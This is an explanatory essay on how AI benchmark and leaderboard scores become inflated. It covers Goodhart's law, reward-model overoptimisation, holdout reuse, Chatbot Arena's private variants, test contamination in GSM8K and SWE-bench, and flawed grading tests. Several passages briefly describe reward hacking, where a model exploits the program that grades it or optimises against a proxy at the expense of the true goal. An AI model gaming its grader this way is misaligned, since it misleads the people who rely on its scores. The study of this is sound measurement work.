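In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe someone who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and who keeps whatever scores above a threshold on M. For a benchmark, G is the capability and M is the score. The paper distinguishes four ways this selection breaks the relationship between G and M.

In the regressional type, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. The ten versions above are an example. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this type unavoidable for any inexact metric.

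In the extremal type, a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong. Up to about 95%, better models get higher scores, but beyond that a model can raise its score only by reproducing the key's mistakes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same four types, notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is sharp.

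The causal type occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which is likely to make the results of two tests correlate less. Likewise, a developer who trains a model on the multiple-choice format may raise its score on medical questions without teaching it medicine.

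The adversarial type requires a second party with its own aims. When buyers choose models by leaderboard, developers have a reason to submit a model made specifically for it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to a perhaps apocryphal story from colonial India, in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A model that exploits the program that grades it is another example of this type.

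These types often occur together. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call the four categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because a symptom alone doesn't show which mechanism caused it.

### Regression to the mean

The regressional type is the easiest to calculate. As in classical test theory, write a model's observed score as X = T + E, with T for its true quality and E for random error. Suppose that T varies between models with a standard deviation of 3 points, that E has a standard deviation of 4, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. Their variances add up to 9 + 16 = 25, so observed scores have a standard deviation of 5. Only 9/25 of the variance, or 36%, reflects real differences between models. The best estimate of a model's quality is

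expected T = average + [σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)] × (X − average)

A model that scores 10 points above average is therefore expected to be only 3.6 points better than average, with the other 6.4 points due to luck. The estimate has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so there is about a 7% chance that the model is actually worse than average.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest type to beat ("just use Bayes!"), and the formula above is the Bayesian correction. If all scores are equally noisy, it shrinks every lead by the same factor, so the ranking can change only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a second model that scores only 7 points above average, but on a longer test with an error of 2 points, has an expected quality 4.8 points above average and should rank ahead of the first.

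When a developer picks the best of several equally good variants, the whole lead is luck. Its expected size depends on how many there are:

| Variants tested | Expected luck of the best, in standard deviations of error | With an error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.0 points |

HumanEval scores have a standard error of 2.9 points at a score of about 84%. If ten equally capable models had independent errors in their scores, the highest score would be 4.5 points too high on average. Variants of one model tend to fail the same problems, so the actual inflation is usually smaller.

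In practice, variants also differ in quality. With the standard deviations of 3 and 4 points used above, the best of ten should score 7.7 points above average, of which 2.8 points come from quality and 4.9 from luck. So choosing by score finds a better model on average, but exaggerates how much better it is. The remedy is to test the winner again on fresh questions and publish only that result.

All these figures assume normally distributed errors, which rarely produce extreme values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends heavily on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Long tails make the strong form more likely. As a crude example,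 if a marking fault gives one variant in two hundred an extra 30 points, someone who tests three variants will probably never encounter it, but someone who tests a thousand will almost certainly choose a variant that has it.

### Past the peak of a reward model

Programs can select far more intensely than people can. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to choose among another model's answers or to train that model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this optimisation goes on for too long. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its judgements, then optimised answers against a proxy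 and measured how the true reward changed.

They did so in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the model's weights. For both, Gao and colleagues measured the optimisation distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in true reward followed these curves:

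best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both values depend on the method and the proxy. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 10 answers by proxy score gains 0.83 units of true reward, and keeping the best of about 150 gains the maximum of 1. Keeping the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66, although it gives the highest proxy score of the three.

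Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, allowed a higher peak. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so equal distances don't mean equal amounts of optimisation.

Regression to the mean can't explain the decline. If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the true reward would keep rising as n grew, but more slowly than the proxy's score. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be worse for the kind of answer that selection favours. Gao and colleagues give answer length as a possible causal example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a proxy may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. They did not expect their experiments to capture the adversarial type, because the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately,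 and they warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, that under best-of-n and some related methods the true reward changes direction at most once, so it may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the name overstates the result, since steady improvement is one of the four cases.

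Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the turning point using both true and proxy rewards. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate this point in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers should accept a limit on optimisation. The two positions are compatible because HedgeTune works where somebody can supply true rewards, while Maier and colleagues are concerned with human goals that nobody can express exactly.

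The curves are a poor guide to how fast a mathematics benchmark will lose its value. Benchmarks and reward models both replace a goal with a number that people or programs then maximise, but a developer usually compares a few dozen candidate models on a benchmark, while a training run may query a reward model millions of times. Many benchmarks also have verified answers, which leave less room for exploitable errors than a learned judgement does. The curves are more relevant to leaderboards based on human preference, because reward models imitate human preferences.

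### Using the same test again and again

Researchers normally guard against luck by keeping a held-out test, a set of questions that the model never trains on. The first result on such a test is unbiased. Once researchers use the results to guide their next decision, information about the test leaks into the model's design, even if the model never trains on the questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, showed this with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict new labels correctly more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored about 63% on the held-out examples and 50% on fresh ones.

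Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, places a program between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst asks for a figure, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. The program calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two results differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program reports the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data.
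4. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out result with some random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout correctly reported an accuracy of about 50%. It can handle far more queries than an ordinary held-out test, as long as few of them reveal a large difference between results on the training data and results on the held-out data.

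*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) examines competitions in which entrants see their score after every submission. An entrant can use these scores to climb the leaderboard without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The entrant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, keeps the 500 or so that scored above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The combined entry scores about 61% on the leaderboard's questions and 50% on any others.

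The Ladder algorithm stops this by revealing less:

1. The organiser fixes a step, say two percentage points.
2. The program scores each submission on the hidden questions.
3. If the score beats the best published so far by more than the step, the program publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise it shows the old best score again.

The first set of random guesses will typically get a published score of about 50%. To raise it, a later set has to exceed 52%, which happens about once in 175 tries, and the next would have to exceed 54%, which practically never happens. A thousand submissions therefore reveal one lucky set of guesses instead of 500. For k submissions and n questions, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best published score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), a bound that grows extremely slowly with the number of submissions. The drawback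 is that real improvements smaller than the step don't show up. They also offer a version that sets the step automatically, based on whether an improvement is statistically significant.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

By 2019, researchers had spent about a decade tuning image classifiers on the same public tests, without a safeguard like the Ladder. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of the best-known benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

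Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that reuse of the old tests had not caused the drop. The models' rankings mostly held. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old questions, the latest models should have gained less on the new tests than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on an old test corresponded to more than a point on its replacement.

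In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to regression to the mean, which arose when the test set was rebuilt. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by how often human labellers agreed that an image showed a given object. That rate is noisy when only a few people label each image. The candidate images were less clear on average than the old ones, so high rates among them were partly due to chance, and the images with those rates were harder than they appeared. Correcting for this left about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points unexplained.

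*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and their scores on a second part, used only once, decide the final ranking. The two sets of scores agreed well, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

Large tests keep the inflation small. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.18 points, so even the best score among a thousand equally good models would be only about 0.6 points too high. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a test that happens to contain unusually easy images raises every score and leaves the order unchanged. Researchers also usually try ideas they have some reason to believe in, rather than random guesses, and drop those that make no clear difference.

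This evidence is reassuring about honest reuse of large tests. Many language model benchmarks are much smaller, with a few hundred questions or fewer, so luck can affect their scores more. The results also do not cover contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a score

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed set of questions. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Because new prompts keep arriving, developers can't memorise an answer key, but they can still select and tune models to win votes.

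A simple average of wins would favour models that had met weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each model i a strength θᵢ:

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × ln θᵢ

A program looks for the strength scores that best explain the recorded votes. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of contests, and a lead of 400 to winning 91%. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched directly, because common opponents link them.

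This inference requires stable conditions and a well-connected network of contests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. They also simulated contests among four models while the mix of prompts changed. Withdrawing one model halfway through produced a different ranking, because its old results did not show how it would do on the new prompts.

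### Private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is best known for its findings on private testing. Arena let companies test unreleased models under codenames, see the results privately and decide which version to release. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues sampled 5,864 contests and asked the models who made them. They attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misreport their origin. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with those companies on the leaderboard.

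How much the practice adds to a score is disputed. The paper's summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but its revised text gives about 50 points for twenty. Both figures come from simulations and depend almost entirely on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from twenty requires about 27. In its reply, Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily.

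The part of the gain due to luck is easier to estimate. A score based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 347/√n, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that the highest-scoring of 50 identical variants would gain 17.7 points, but their approximation overestimates the gain. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected gain is about 14 points. Arena's own estimate is 11. A model with a 14-point lead wins 52% of contests instead of 50%.

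Now suppose that the 50 variants really differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest score should be about 47 points above average, of which about 43 are real and only 4 are luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, and point out that no number of votes would remove it. Arena replies that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that benchmarks are meant to help developers find their best model. Arena is right that most of the gain would remain in fresh votes, so little of it is score inflation. But those votes would only show that Arena's visitors like the variant, and a rival who submits one version can't pick the best of several.

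Singh and colleagues also ran live tests. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. As Arena pointed out, the margins of error overlap (about 20 points either way). This doesn't undermine the experiment, which was meant to show that luck alone can move a model several places. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. This gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

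### Tuning for the voters

Private testing also gives companies more of the prompts that visitors type. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the following month. To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, the model did slightly worse with Arena data than without it.

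Arena objects that ArenaHard doesn't represent the live site because it uses fixed prompts and a language model as its judge. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two. But that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data, which would be another case of the causal type of failure. The experiment is good evidence that tuning for this kind of prompt works, but weaker evidence of how many places a model would gain on the leaderboard.

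Preference scores also depend on the judge. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had GPT-4o and Claude judge both copies on 805 prompts. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7 points on an Arena-style scale when GPT-4o judged, but the copy trained on Claude's answers led by 81 when Claude judged. The two judges had almost the same Arena rating, so the difference reflects their preferences more than their competence.

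In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its new model Llama 4 Maverick, labelled "experimental", to Arena, then called LMArena. It came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. This version was customised for human preference, but many users assumed it was the model Meta had released. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted. Once tested, the released version ranked below older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*.

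Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically prohibited customised versions, and Meta had labelled the model correctly. But LMArena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers." More votes would not have corrected the score, because visitors preferred the experimental model's answers, but it was a mistake to read that score as a measurement of the model people could download.

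### What Arena changed

Arena denied having a secret policy favouring large companies. It said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. But it also promised to state explicitly that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the published rules had not made this clear.

Arena also planned that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it received 2,000 fresh votes after release. Arena's rules, last updated on April 30, 2026, go further in one respect by marking the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes, however many variants the provider tried. A released model must remain available to developers for at least 30 days, or Arena will remove it from the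 leaderboard. Once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it or suppress the result.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to strictly limit the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. The policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets providers test several variants privately and withdraw an unreleased model before its test is complete.

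The preliminary mark addresses luck, though perhaps not completely. If Arena adds the fresh votes to the old ones, a 14-point gain from luck after 3,000 votes would still be about 8 points after another 2,000. Counting only votes cast after release would remove that gain at once. Under either method, a company that can test 27 variants on voters and release the one they like best would keep its advantage.

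## When test material reaches the training data

Contamination, which is exposure to test questions or close copies of them during training, can inflate a model's score even when nobody selected the model for a lucky result. It is hard to avoid because most public benchmarks are on the internet, where developers also collect training text.

Training can raise a benchmark score in three ways. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. A model that has memorised this problem answers 624 without doing any arithmetic, which won't help it with other problems. A second model may have trained on a near-copy, in which Anna writes four-page letters to three friends, and learned a method that fits James's problem and few others. A third may have practised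 on thousands of unrelated word problems and learned to work in steps and finish with a number. That helps with every problem of this kind, including new ones, and breaks no rule of testing.

### How to look for contamination

Someone with access to the training data can search it for test questions. The usual method removes any training text that shares a long enough run of words with a test question. Earlier research reviewed in *BAITBENCH* (2026) found that this matching misses paraphrased questions, and that datasets derived from a benchmark can leak its content without repeating its wording.

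Newer checks therefore compare meaning too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The comparison used the task instructions but not the benchmarks' answers, so it could miss a training task that led to the same solution from a different description. It also covered only the new training tasks, not the text the underlying model had already been trained on.

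Outsiders seldom have the training data, so they have to test the model. They can ask it to reproduce details of a test item. If it supplies an arbitrary name that it could not have worked out, it was almost certainly trained on the item or something derived from it. If it fails, that is only weak evidence that it wasn't, just as a failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A less demanding method measures the probability the model assigns to the test's text. Text from the training data tends to get a higher probability, but so does conventional text that the model was never trained on.

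A third approach is to write a parallel test, with new questions of the same kind, and measure how far scores drop. This comes closest to measuring score inflation itself, as long as the two tests are equally difficult. A fourth approach is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends, or to compare models from before and after a benchmark appeared. But later questions may be harder, and newer models may be better for reasons unrelated to contamination.

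### A second GSM8K

In 2024 the data company Scale AI spent about $180,000 on annotators to create a parallel version of GSM8K, called GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe how they built it:

1. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one of the same length, without help from a language model.
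2. Reviewers checked each problem, and other annotators solved it without seeing the answer. If the answers differed, the problem was out. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 survived this stage and a final quality audit.
3. The researchers discarded more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models find bigger numbers harder. This left 1,205.

They then checked whether the two tests were equally difficult. Annotators who had to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another 14 annotators solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new test was probably no harder. Models released before GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests, but this is weaker evidence because one of them, the largest version of GPT-2, scored below 1% on each, and a difference in difficulty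 would hardly show in scores that low.

Zhang and colleagues gave more than 60 models both tests with the same prompt. These are some of the results:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

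Yi's drop is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although as the largest of 60 drops it probably includes some bad luck. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the scores of the frontier models of the time hardly dropped. Even the models with inflated scores had real ability. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, close to the 54% that Llama 2 solved with 25 times as many parameters.

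The size of a drop also depends on the prompt. When the worked examples in the prompt came from outside GSM8K and the answer format changed, Yi's drop shrank to 5.8 points and Phi-2's to 3.4. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored only 18.7% on GSM8K and did 3.1 points better on GSM1k. With the alternative prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 6.4 points lower on GSM1k. The marking program rejected correct answers in the wrong format, so the standard prompt probably hid most of the model's ability and the inflation in its GSM8K score.

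A model whose score doesn't drop on new questions may still have seen the test, because memorised answers add points only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. If a model can solve 93% of the problems and has memorised a random 40% of the answers, it gains at most 40% of the remaining 7 points, or 2.8. Zhang and colleagues think the strongest models had learned to reason well enough that exposure didn't matter. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and that Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

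Memorisation explains only part of the drops. Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was weak. The paper gives 0.36 as the correlation in one place and as its square in another. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet their scores barely dropped. Math-Shepherd's score dropped by 7.2 points although it gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model passed on the reasoning steps of GSM8K solutions. They add that some developers may have collected training problems similar to the benchmark's, or chosen among versions of a model by GSM8K score.

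### The same practice for every model

Legitimate practice can distort comparisons without any leak. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had any tuning for conversation. They divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report adding question-and-answer data to the main training run or choosing its ingredients by their effect on benchmark scores. They then fitted this formula:

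accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the training compute, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and α is the rate of improvement beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

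Next, the researchers trained every model on the same practice questions. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the newer models led by 0.5 points on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. The training had raised the older models' scores a great deal and the newer models' scores only a little.

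That result alone doesn't show that practice caused the original lead, so the researchers tried to create the lead artificially. Using only older models, they gave the practice to one copy of each. The practised copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When both copies then received further practice, the lead fell to 0.6.

Another experiment separates the effect of practice from that of memorised questions. ARC, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are normally run without showing the model the possible answers. The tester checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With this method, newer and older models differed by 1.2 points or less. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points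 on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so the newer models' advantage was skill at multiple choice. On MMLU, their lead almost vanished when the researchers stopped listing the options.

Equal practice also removed much of the apparent progress after November 2023. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score at each level of training compute, the improvement since that date was only about a sixth as large after equal practice. Newer models could still be far cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, closely matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 70B, which had used a similar amount of training compute.

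Practice also bears on the dispute over emergent abilities. After 64,000 practice examples, models began to beat guessing on MMLU with about a twentieth of the training compute they had needed before. Smaller models evidently had some of the knowledge but could not yet handle the format. Changing the scoring rule would not have revealed this, because performance on MMLU still rose sharply when measured by the Brier score.

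### Inflation or elicitation?

General practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't inflate scores, because a model that has learned to handle the format will do just as well on new questions. On MMLU, this practice is better described as elicitation, because it brought out knowledge that the older models already had.

The GSM8K result is less clear, because training three times on the same 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model a good deal of arithmetic reasoning as well as reveal what it already had. Equal scores after this training show that the older models could catch up, but not that they had the ability all along.

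Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, more than 2,000 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers consider a ban on task practice unenforceable and recommend giving every model that practice before comparing them. Comparing models this way suits a company that will fine-tune whichever one it picks. Someone who will use a model as it comes should compare the unadjusted scores, preferably in a format close to the intended use. A developer's extra practice benefits that person if the work resembles the test; otherwise, the higher score is a problem of construct validity.

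### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, illustrates all of these problems and adds faulty marking. It tests whether an AI agent can repair real software. The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, report faults and propose fixes. Each task works as follows:

1. The agent receives a report of a fault that the project's programmers have since fixed, along with the code as it was before the fix.
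2. It edits the code without seeing the tests that will judge the result.
3. A program runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to check that the agent has repaired the fault.
4. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to check that nothing else has broken. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

The programmers wrote the tests for their own fix, so the tests can reject other valid fixes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), one test requires a warning message whose exact wording was decided in a discussion that the agent never sees. To remove such cases, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three of them reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one excluded it. They found that 38.3% of the descriptions were too vague and that 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject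 valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's best score with an open-source scaffold was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the rise came from Verified's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks. The original benchmark had therefore understated what GPT-4o could do. OpenAI warned in the same announcement that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks, since the bugs and their fixes were public.

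### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To examine whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

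In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one implementation. For example, one task for the program Pylint is to produce diagrams that take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working solution fails if it uses another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One human fix in SymPy, a mathematics library, repaired three faults, and the tests cover all three although the task describes only one.

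OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly and the rest were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. There may be more flawed tasks, since the audit did not cover tasks that o3 solved reliably, and o3 may have solved some flawed ones because it had seen the fix.

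Contamination helps an agent more when the tests are faulty. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't mention, an agent can only guess the name unless it has seen the fix. As agents solve more of the sound tasks, a growing share of any further gain has to come from the flawed ones. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, equal to 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework used in the task, had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

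That example also shows that a model can be trained on an answer without being trained on the benchmark. Django's release notes are ordinary training material for a programming model, and a human expert might remember them too. A developer could delete every copy of SWE-bench from the training data and still train on the answers, because they are part of the software's history.

### What the models could reproduce

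OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, three leading models of the time, for exposure to the tasks. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the human-written fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to get the target model to reveal details. One judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. Another checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in the strongest cases, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

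All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini supplied the corrected code for a Django task from its identification number alone. Claude named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the comment above the lines that the human fix removed. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix after a hint that a function should not query the database when the username is missing. The hint nearly gives away the solution, but the model's code also checked for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.

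These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but the effect on scores is uncertain. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but gives no figure for the difference. It also did not publish the share of tasks affected or a comparison with recent tasks that the models could not have seen. Claude's quotation came from the old version of the code, which an agent can already see during the test, so its advantage would be knowing which lines to remove.

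OpenAI has a stake in this benchmark because it sells programming models that compete on it, and progress on the benchmark had slowed when OpenAI recommended that everyone stop reporting scores. But it described contamination in its own model first, and it had helped to create the benchmark. The tasks are public, so anyone can check its examples of faulty tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page provides some outside support. It labels the benchmark "Flawed", refers to Epoch's own review and uses only the 484 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own systems. Epoch has its own tie to OpenAI, which paid for Epoch's FrontierMath.

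### The move to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In its test for exposure, OpenAI found some cases with SWE-bench Pro too, but they were rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

The best score on the replacement, Pro, reportedly rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI reportedly estimated that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. If both figures are right and no honest solution could pass a broken task, the highest honest score would be about 70%, ten points below the record. That gap wouldn't prove exposure to test material, because a task can also be broken when its tests accept wrong solutions, and a good agent may guess what an unreasonable test requires. Part of the rise may also come from better scaffolds and larger token budgets. To measure how much of the 57-point gain reflects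 better programming, someone would have to rerun the old and new models on the sound tasks under one protocol.

### Private, dated and refreshed tests

One remedy is to keep the questions secret, as Scale AI did with GSM1k. But when a model runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there, so they are not completely secret. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies do not usually train on such data, but they held back some problems in case the main set leaked. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three open-source models of different origins reached 95%, so that outsiders could eventually check it.

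Another remedy is to test a model only on material that appeared after its training data ended. In a test like SWE-bench, that means recently fixed bugs. Each new release makes more of the test unusable, because newer models may have trained on the older tasks. The remaining set may be too small to distinguish models with similar scores. With 100 tasks and a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 points.

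Testers can also replace the questions regularly, but they must match the difficulty of each new set to that of the old one. Running several old models on both sets would help to correct for a difference, but only if those models had not memorised the first set. New questions are also expensive. GSM1k's school arithmetic problems cost about $150 each, and expert questions presumably cost far more.

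Private testing also requires trust in whoever writes the questions. Bansal and Maini note that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while also ranking their models. A company that sells training data has a reason to design tests that favour its clients. Even without that intent, the same annotators may write training answers and later judge the models, and prefer the style they taught. The experiment in which Claude favoured the model trained on Claude's answers simulated this with language models in place of annotators, so it doesn't show how large the bias is at any real company. Bansal and Maini recommend that testers disclose their financial ties and keep the people who supply training data apart from those who run evaluations.

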